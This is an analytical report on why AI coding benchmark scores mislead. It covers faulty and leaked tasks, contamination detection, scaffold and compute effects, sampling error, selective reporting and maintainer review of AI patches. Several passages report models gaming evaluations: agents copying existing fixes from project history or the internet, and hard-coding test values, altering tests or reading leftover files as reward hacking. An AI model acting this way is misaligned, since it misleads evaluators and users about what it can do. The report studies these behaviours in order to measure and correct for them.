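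A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. If 200 of the 731 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105:

$$587-(731-249)=105$$

Weak tests make some broken tasks too easy, and the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose faulty tests or instructions should have made them harder to pass. Using the agents' lower figures, the minimum is 26. In either case, the model must have met some unstated requirements by guessing or by using information from outside the task.

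*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures are higher, but they fall to 23% and 25%, close to the audit's upper figure, when tasks with weak tests are left out.

### How faults and leaks change a score

Strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and leaked answers raise them. A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose an AI model writes correct code for a share $a$ of tasks. A share $s$ of tasks have tests that are too strict, and correct code meets their unstated demands with probability $r$. Another share $w$ have weak tests, which wrong code passes with probability $g$. The expected score is then

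$$\text{score} = a - a\,s\,(1-r) + (1-a)\,w\,g$$

As a model improves, it loses more points to strict tests (the middle term) and gains fewer from weak ones (the last term). Suppose $s$ is 20%, $w$ is 10%, $r$ is 10% and $g$ is 50%. A model that can really do 30% of the tasks scores about 28%, and one that can do 80% scores about 67%, so the benchmark understates the difference between them. If the stronger model has also seen the original fixes and knows the unstated details 90% of the time, its score rises to about 79% even though its ability hasn't changed. In this example the leak roughly offsets the effect of the strict tests, but a model that remembers whole fixes can score above its real ability.

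*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. For 223 of those, the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than it needed to, so the total overstates how many tasks were badly broken. But 141 tasks had tests with an unstated requirement, which can fail a solution that follows the instructions. By comparison, 34 had inadequate tests, and 22 had instructions that gave away part of the solution.

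One of the unstated requirements concerned a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions led models to report a name as "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". After the team added the missing detail, all five systems it tried solved the task, which none had solved before. Another task had tests that were too lenient. A cache that stored nothing could pass them, so the team removed the task. Before releasing a repaired instruction, the team had an engineer who hadn't seen the original task write a solution from the new text alone. That solution had to pass the hidden tests.

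On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of eleven systems scored 87.2%. Faulty tasks had evidently caused many of the leading models' failures. But the remaining tasks are old and public, so models may have passed some of them from memory. Passing repaired tests also doesn't mean a project's maintainers would accept the code.

Agents can also copy an answer during the test. A copy of a project normally includes a record of past changes, and if the benchmark's builders leave in changes made after the issue was reported, the agent can find the fix there. An agent with internet access can download it. The programming tool company Cursor had an agent read records of test runs to see how often this happened. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it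 solved.

When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine. The model had copied fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a leading model, which had copied the reference solution in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them.

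Copying still distorts comparisons because some models do it much more than others. Hyrax (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each lost only about a point under Cursor's restrictions, while gmagazine reports a loss of 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Newer models also copied more than older ones, so copying can exaggerate progress. Epoch AI already guards against copying in its *SWE-bench Verified* runs by blocking the network and deleting the later project history. Memorized answers are harder to deal with because nobody can delete what a model has learned.

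### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is a recall probe, in which a researcher gives the model too little information to solve a task and checks what it can reproduce. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025), an early example, tested whether models could name the file that contained a bug. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), they were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on files from outside the benchmark. The second figure shows how often a model can guess the file name without having seen the task, so the difference between the two is better evidence of memory than the 76% alone.

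In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity helps. In their recall probe, each model they tested showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then disguised the projects but kept the same bugs. They reworded the issues, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and consistently replaced project-specific names, so that Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

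Unfamiliar names could make the work harder for any programmer, whether or not they had seen the code before. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17% with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise itself did no harm. The check isn't very sensitive, though, because 17% is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on the older benchmark, and the same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks. Familiarity didn't explain the stronger models' lead, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash was 26 points ahead of GPT-5.4-mini before the disguise and 31 points ahead after it.

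Another approach is to remove the tasks a model has probably seen and recalculate the score. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) first asks a model to complete pieces of code that recur within one project but are rare elsewhere. If the model succeeds often enough, the project was probably in its training data. *BenchChecker* then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. The method was usually right on three open models whose training data was public.

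For most of the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The top entry scored 78.8% on the full set and 74.7% on the remainder, a relative drop of 5.2%. Models from 2023 had dropped by as much as 42.5%. The drop has therefore shrunk, whereas it should have grown if newer models had only been memorising more of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also found drops above 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. Only about 25 of those tasks remained, however, so two or three results could account for much of the difference. The data ends in October 2025, before the newest models.

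### Results on new and private tasks

Testing a model on tasks created after it was trained avoids having to work out what it remembers. SWE-rebench regularly collects new tasks from GitHub. Companies can also keep tasks private, as Scale AI does with 276 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the code of 18 start-ups. The table compares successive models' gains on familiar tests with their gains on newer or private ones.

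| Older and newer model | Familiar public test | Newer or private test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 76.4% to 78.2% (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.8% to 51.7% (SWE-rebench, January 2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 76.4% to 78.2% (SWE-bench Verified) | 48.4% to 58.2% (CursorBench) |
| Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 | 55.0% to 61.5% (SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks) | 44.7% to 51.5% (SWE-Bench Pro, private tasks) |
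| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 88.6% to 97.0% (SWE-bench Verified) | about 44% to 62.1% (Senior SWE-Bench) |

The SWE-bench Verified scores are from Vals AI, which ran these models on the same simple scaffold. The older model's SWE-rebench score is from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and the newer model's is from AI-Radar. BestHub's *Cursor's Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* gives the CursorBench results. The figures for Meta's Muse Spark are from two copies of Scale AI's leaderboard, one from Wombatech in June 2026 and the other from Morph later that year. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 40% higher than Opus 4.8 on Snorkel's Senior SWE-Bench, which implies that Opus 4.8 scored about 44%.

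In all four comparisons, the gains are at least as large on the newer and private tests, where they should shrink or vanish if leaked answers had produced them. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 barely showed on SWE-bench Verified but appeared on two other tests. No single comparison is strong evidence. The January round of SWE-rebench had only 48 tasks, so a gain of eight points is about four tasks. The private scores for Muse Spark have margins of error of nearly six points each, and Cursor and Snorkel AI ran their own benchmarks. Together, though, these results make it unlikely that inflated scores explain most of the recent gains.

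Models score much lower on new tasks, but this is not necessarily a sign of leaks. New tasks may be harder, and their difficulty varies. Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% in SWE-rebench's January round and 65.3% in February's, which AI Productivity describes as having new tasks and looser limits on the agent. The model hadn't changed, so scores from different rounds can't be compared.

Rankings hold up less well than gains. Opus 4.6 led MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper Chinese model, by four points on SWE-bench Verified but by 12 on the January tasks. Muse Spark beat Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks but scored slightly lower on the private ones, a difference within the margin of error.

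*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of this kind, has 100 tasks commissioned from engineers who knew the projects well. The engineers could not use any bug that already had a public fix, and each had to write their own solution. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. The team tried other valid solutions on 35 tasks to catch tests that were too strict, and deliberate cheats on 30 to catch tests that were too weak.

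In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a gap too small to rank one above the other. Claude Fable 5.1 followed at 46.5%, although it had scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 32.2%, although Grok had led Gemini by more than 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. These scores include partial credit, and even Opus 5.5 earned full marks in only about a quarter of its attempts.

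Leaked answers might explain some of these reversals, but so might the type of task, the scoring or the scaffold. The team also chose tasks that were difficult for the leading models, so the results don't show how often a model would succeed on everyday requests. The changes were new, but most of the projects were public, and the models had probably trained on their code.

Keeping tasks private also makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its tests, which they can't do for the 76 ExpertCrowd tasks that remain hidden. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes the results of any audits, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. A private benchmark could publish most of that without giving away the answers.

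## How test conditions and reporting change a score

Even on a benchmark with fair tests and no leaked answers, a score also depends on the tester's choice of scaffold, time limit, number of attempts and model version. The company then chooses which results to publish. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the usual gap between a model and its successor.

### Scaffold and hardware

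*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 39 tasks in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report the results. At the same effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 solved 82.1%, one task fewer than GPT-5.4 at a higher effort setting. So either model could score higher, depending on the scaffold.

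Most measured effects are smaller. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that SWE-bench Verified scores differ between scaffolds by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two other Chinese models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed by at most eight points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Customers usually pay by the token, so two scaffolds with similar scores can produce very different bills.

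Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far leaderboards can be trusted to rank models, using about 31,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

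Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is how much their relative standing changes from task to task, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is leftover noise. The benchmark has $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the task and noise terms but not the scaffold term, and nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.1.

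Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A customer who buys a complete coding agent can therefore trust a leaderboard more than a company like ZeroPath can, since ZeroPath connects each new model to its own software.

A faulty scaffold can also make a model's improvement look larger than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who saw a newer model score much higher than an older one. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared when the engineer fixed the defect.

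The computing resources available to an agent can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below three points unless the test setups are documented and match.

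### Reasoning effort and budget

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they write out for themselves before answering. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* compared the settings of GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that combines several tests. The model scored 51 at the lowest setting and 61 at the highest, while the estimated cost per task rose from $0.18 to $0.95. A company that tests its new model at the highest setting will therefore report a larger improvement than customers get at cheaper settings. But in tests of older models for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), extra effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

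A token budget limits how many tokens a model can use over a whole attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far larger budgets than usual. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens, the top of the normal range, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. But smaller budgets do hold models back. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%.

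Test conditions can exaggerate improvement, but a tight token limit can understate it, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. In AISI's security tests, the length of task that the best models could complete grew about 60% faster over the past year with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A customer who pays for only a short attempt may therefore see little of what a new model can do.

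### Repeated attempts

When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer to each SWE-Bench Pro task, the share solved rose by 14.4 points between the first submission and the best result. Most of this gain didn't require feedback, since scores rose by 12.7 points even when the models weren't told whether an answer was right.

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, has an opposite called pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

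$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the relevant figure when something can reliably pick out the good attempt, such as a complete set of tests, and pass^k is relevant when every attempt has to succeed. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that fails every third request, which no company could use however good its best answers are.

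The table shows what an improvement from 80% to 90% per attempt is worth in different situations.

| Situation | 80% per attempt | 90% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one attempt | 80% | 90% |
| One task, at least one success in three (pass@3) | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| One task, three successes in three (pass^3) | 51.2% | 72.9% |
| Ten-step job, one attempt per step | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| Ten-step job, up to three checked attempts per step | 92.3% | 99.0% |

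In a ten-step job where every step must work the first time, the newer model finishes more than three times as often as the older one. If a reliable check catches each failed step and the agent can try again, the older model finishes 92% of the time and the newer one adds less than seven percentage points. For a single task with three checked attempts, hardly anyone would notice the difference. Two companies could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same new model was a big improvement.

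These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. A model that scores 80% might succeed four times out of five on every task, or it might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, pass@10 and pass^10 are both 80%, so retrying doesn't help. When tasks differ in difficulty, using the average score in the formulas overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. According to TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, an agent using the older model GPT-4o completed more than 60% of tasks in a single run of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, but less than 25% in all of eight runs. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

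Steps within a job aren't independent either. If failures cluster in a few difficult jobs, the model finishes more ten-step jobs on the first try than the table shows.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models succeeded more consistently on five of six benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, when they looked only at tasks that a model had solved in at least two separate attempts.

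### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its builders could have chosen, so a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. If two models with scores near 80% each took a separate set of 500 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a margin of error of about five points, so a two-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise.

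Models normally take the same tasks, however, which makes the comparison more precise because only the tasks on which their results differ matter. A two-point gain on 500 tasks is a net gain of ten tasks. Suppose the newer model solves 12 tasks that the older one failed and fails two that the older one solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the numbers are 30 and 20, the net gain is still ten, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the two percentages in an announcement.

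The top three scores on Vals AI's final SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so first and third place were four tasks apart. Even if the leader solved every task the third model solved plus four more, the gap could still be due to chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

The same model's score can also change from one run to the next. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports two runs of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative, and neither more runs nor more tasks will correct for an unsuitable scaffold.

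### Model variants and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Two versions of a model can share a name but perform differently. In 2026, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial computer network. The earlier version could not complete the attack, while the later one completed it in three of ten attempts.

The best-known dispute over variants concerned Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, appeared there. The site's operators said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its matchups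 with other models, added the publicly downloadable version to the site and tightened their rules.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Since every score includes some luck, the highest of several is on average too high, even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

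LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested that private testing could add as much as 100 points, but LMArena replied that this number depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expected it to fade as new votes arrived. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company.

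The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because choosing the best of several scores benefits from this kind of noise. But LMArena's estimate suggests the effect is small. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of head-to-head contests. LMArena also argued that any larger boost must come from a better model. That is true if "better" means better at winning votes, but the Llama 4 episode showed that a company can optimise a model specifically for votes.

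Arena has since changed its rules. As of April 2026, it requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. It marks the score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. Arena still lets companies test several anonymous variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on hiding scores and a strict limit on the number of variants.

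### Choosing which results to publish

A company can make a new model look better by choosing which benchmark scores to report. Suppose the model is no better than the old one, and each of ten benchmarks favours one or the other by chance. On average, five will favour the new model, and a table of only those five would look like steady progress. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 included a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led, but readers can't tell from the table what, if anything, Google left out.

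In Nadgir and colleagues' results, which model scored higher depended on the set of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2 on the main set, with 97.4% to GPT-5.2's 94.9%. On a second set, drawn mostly from other scientific fields, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 89.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. The models differed by only one task on the first set and two on the second, so neither result shows which model is better, but a company could have published either result alone.

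Scores can differ just as much under the same benchmark name. In October 2026, Morph listed three numbers that people had called the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. The highest was Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9%, from a list of scores reported by the companies themselves. The other two, Muse Spark 1.1's scores on Scale AI's public and private tasks, were about 28 and 38 points lower.

Evaluators may also leave out tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, because the others wouldn't run properly on its systems. If a model scored 75% on those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 71.5%. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

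### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

An agent may pass the checks without doing the assigned task. It might hard-code the values the tests expect, change the tests, or find the answer in a leftover file. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good grade.

Researchers can measure shortcut-taking by reading the records of what agents did. Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search these records for suspicious steps, then checked the flagged runs themselves. In the original version of their benchmark, 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result from an existing file instead of running the code. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to reveal these faults. After the team corrected the benchmark, the top five agents still scored between 97.4% and 100%,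 so they evidently didn't need the shortcuts. Searching the records finds only the kinds of behaviour that researchers think to look for.

Another way is to block the shortcut and rerun the test, as Cursor did with existing fixes. A model that takes a shortcut may well be able to do the task without one, but its score is no evidence that it can.

### Why scores agree across benchmarks

Benchmarks mostly agree about which models are best. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Many of the problems above affect one benchmark at a time, so if they dominated the results, benchmarks should agree less than they do.

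This agreement makes it possible to combine many benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its simplest form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A mistake in one benchmark has little effect on an index built from dozens. Hardy and colleagues likewise estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. It is therefore very unlikely that flukes of testing explain the large differences between models released years apart.

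Agreement is much weaker evidence for comparing a model with its immediate successor. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it is little help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds reads better. Epoch AI similarly warns that its correlations are higher when the models span many years. Small differences in the index are also less reliable near a benchmark's ceiling. In a simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, the uncertainty in an AI's estimated capability is about five times as large when the AI scores 95% on one hard mathematics test as when it scores 50%.

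The correlation between benchmark scores doesn't prove that models have one general ability, since developers may be working on every field separately. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single common factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics from the others. Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other, which fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that progress in one field doesn't automatically carry over to others.

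Finally, all the scores in these comparisons come from benchmarks. *C* estimates how well a model tends to do on tests of this kind, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this is related to real capability but not identical to it. Benchmarks that use automatic checks could all give the same model the highest pass rate without measuring whether anyone would want to use its code.

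## Whether maintainers would accept the code

The simplest way to find out whether maintainers would accept a model's code is to ask them. METR tried a rough version of this in August 2025, partly to help explain its earlier trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, then had it attempt each task once and judged whether the project could merge the code (add it to the official version) without substantial extra work. The agent often wrote working code that the project couldn't use as it was, because it lacked proper tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

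That comparison covered only one model, and METR did the reviewing itself. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the work of five models.

### METR's blind review

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Epoch AI had already run them on the benchmark, and 265 of the 296 patches had passed the hidden tests. METR based its main results on those 265 and counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

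The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of the project's old code. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models, since nobody had asked the models to write proper ones.

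METR couldn't completely hide which code was AI-written. Maintainers might remember the real fix, and AI-written code has recognisable patterns. One reviewer objected to what looked like a "useless AI slop comment". But METR found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again.

### The 68% baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. On average, though, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals must have been over small matters on which maintainers differ. They were also reviewing old code without their usual checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

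METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers were as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones.

Adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Its averages imply that they rejected about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

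The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At 55%, the models' adjusted acceptance rate would be higher but still about 16 points below the automated score, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

METR could also have undercounted good patches by assuming maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. That sample wasn't random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in about a tenth of the whole benchmark. Still, correcting for the error rate METR found made little difference to its results.

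METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate (here 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
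| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few very short or very long tasks, which forced METR to extrapolate. METR trusts only the conclusion that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' decisions.

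### Reasons for refusal

Maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't solve the issue, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, for instance if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but its failures were less serious because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

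Some of these complaints are matters of taste, as Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul said in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He added that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. The 68% baseline corrects for some of this, because the human patches faced the same tastes. Taste also can't explain the patches that didn't fix the bug. *Position* (2026), which argues that coding benchmarks are a poor match for the work agents now do, cites a separate check of patches that had counted as solving their tasks. Of those patches, 7.8% failed tests that the project's developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the original fix when run.

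In ordinary work, an author whose patch is refused over a pointless comment can quickly remove the comment and resubmit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so a patch with a pointless comment counted the same as one that left the bug in place. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompts and scaffolds could fix many of the quality problems. If so, part of the gap fits the blocked-ability reading.

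### Whether quality rises more slowly than scores

Whether the gap was growing matters more to the dispute about new models than how large it was. METR fitted straight lines through the five models' results by release date and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, and METR calls this only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

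The estimate also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so acceptance could be rising much more slowly than scores or much faster. Acceptance lagged the score by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest, but on scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster than the score (standard error 10.0).

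Without the adjustment for the human baseline, the difference was 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers who reject a third of good patches make any improvement look smaller. If the share of good patches rises by ten points, the share these reviewers accept rises by only about seven.

The two estimates are more useful together, because they show how fast acceptance itself was rising. If the automated score rises by *s* points a year and unadjusted acceptance by *m*, then

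$$s - m = 15.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s - \frac{m}{0.68} = 9.6$$

These give *m* ≈ 12.5 and *s* ≈ 28, so adjusted acceptance was rising by about 18 points a year. Even if METR's main estimate is exactly right, about two-thirds of the improvement in scores also appeared in the maintainers' decisions. But much of that increase comes from the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later models.

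The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects even tenfold gaps to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, as judged by maintainers, at about a seventh of 50 minutes. At Becker's pace, that horizon would reach 50 minutes in models released about 8 to 17 months later. Both forecasts depend on the time horizon by maintainers growing as fast as the one by tests, and five models are too few to tell whether it does.

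### The claim that models had stopped improving

The Entropic Thoughts blog essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Looking only at the acceptance rates, it identifies a possible step up around the end of 2024, followed by a flat line. It then tests a rising line, a step and a completely flat line by leaving out each of the five models in turn, fitting each shape to the other four and predicting the missing one. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

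Those errors are very close together. The typical misses, which are their square roots, are 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, while sampling alone gives each acceptance rate a standard error of about four points.

The test also puts a rising line at a disadvantage. When a line has to predict a point that it wasn't fitted to, its error is

$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_i-\bar t)^2}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

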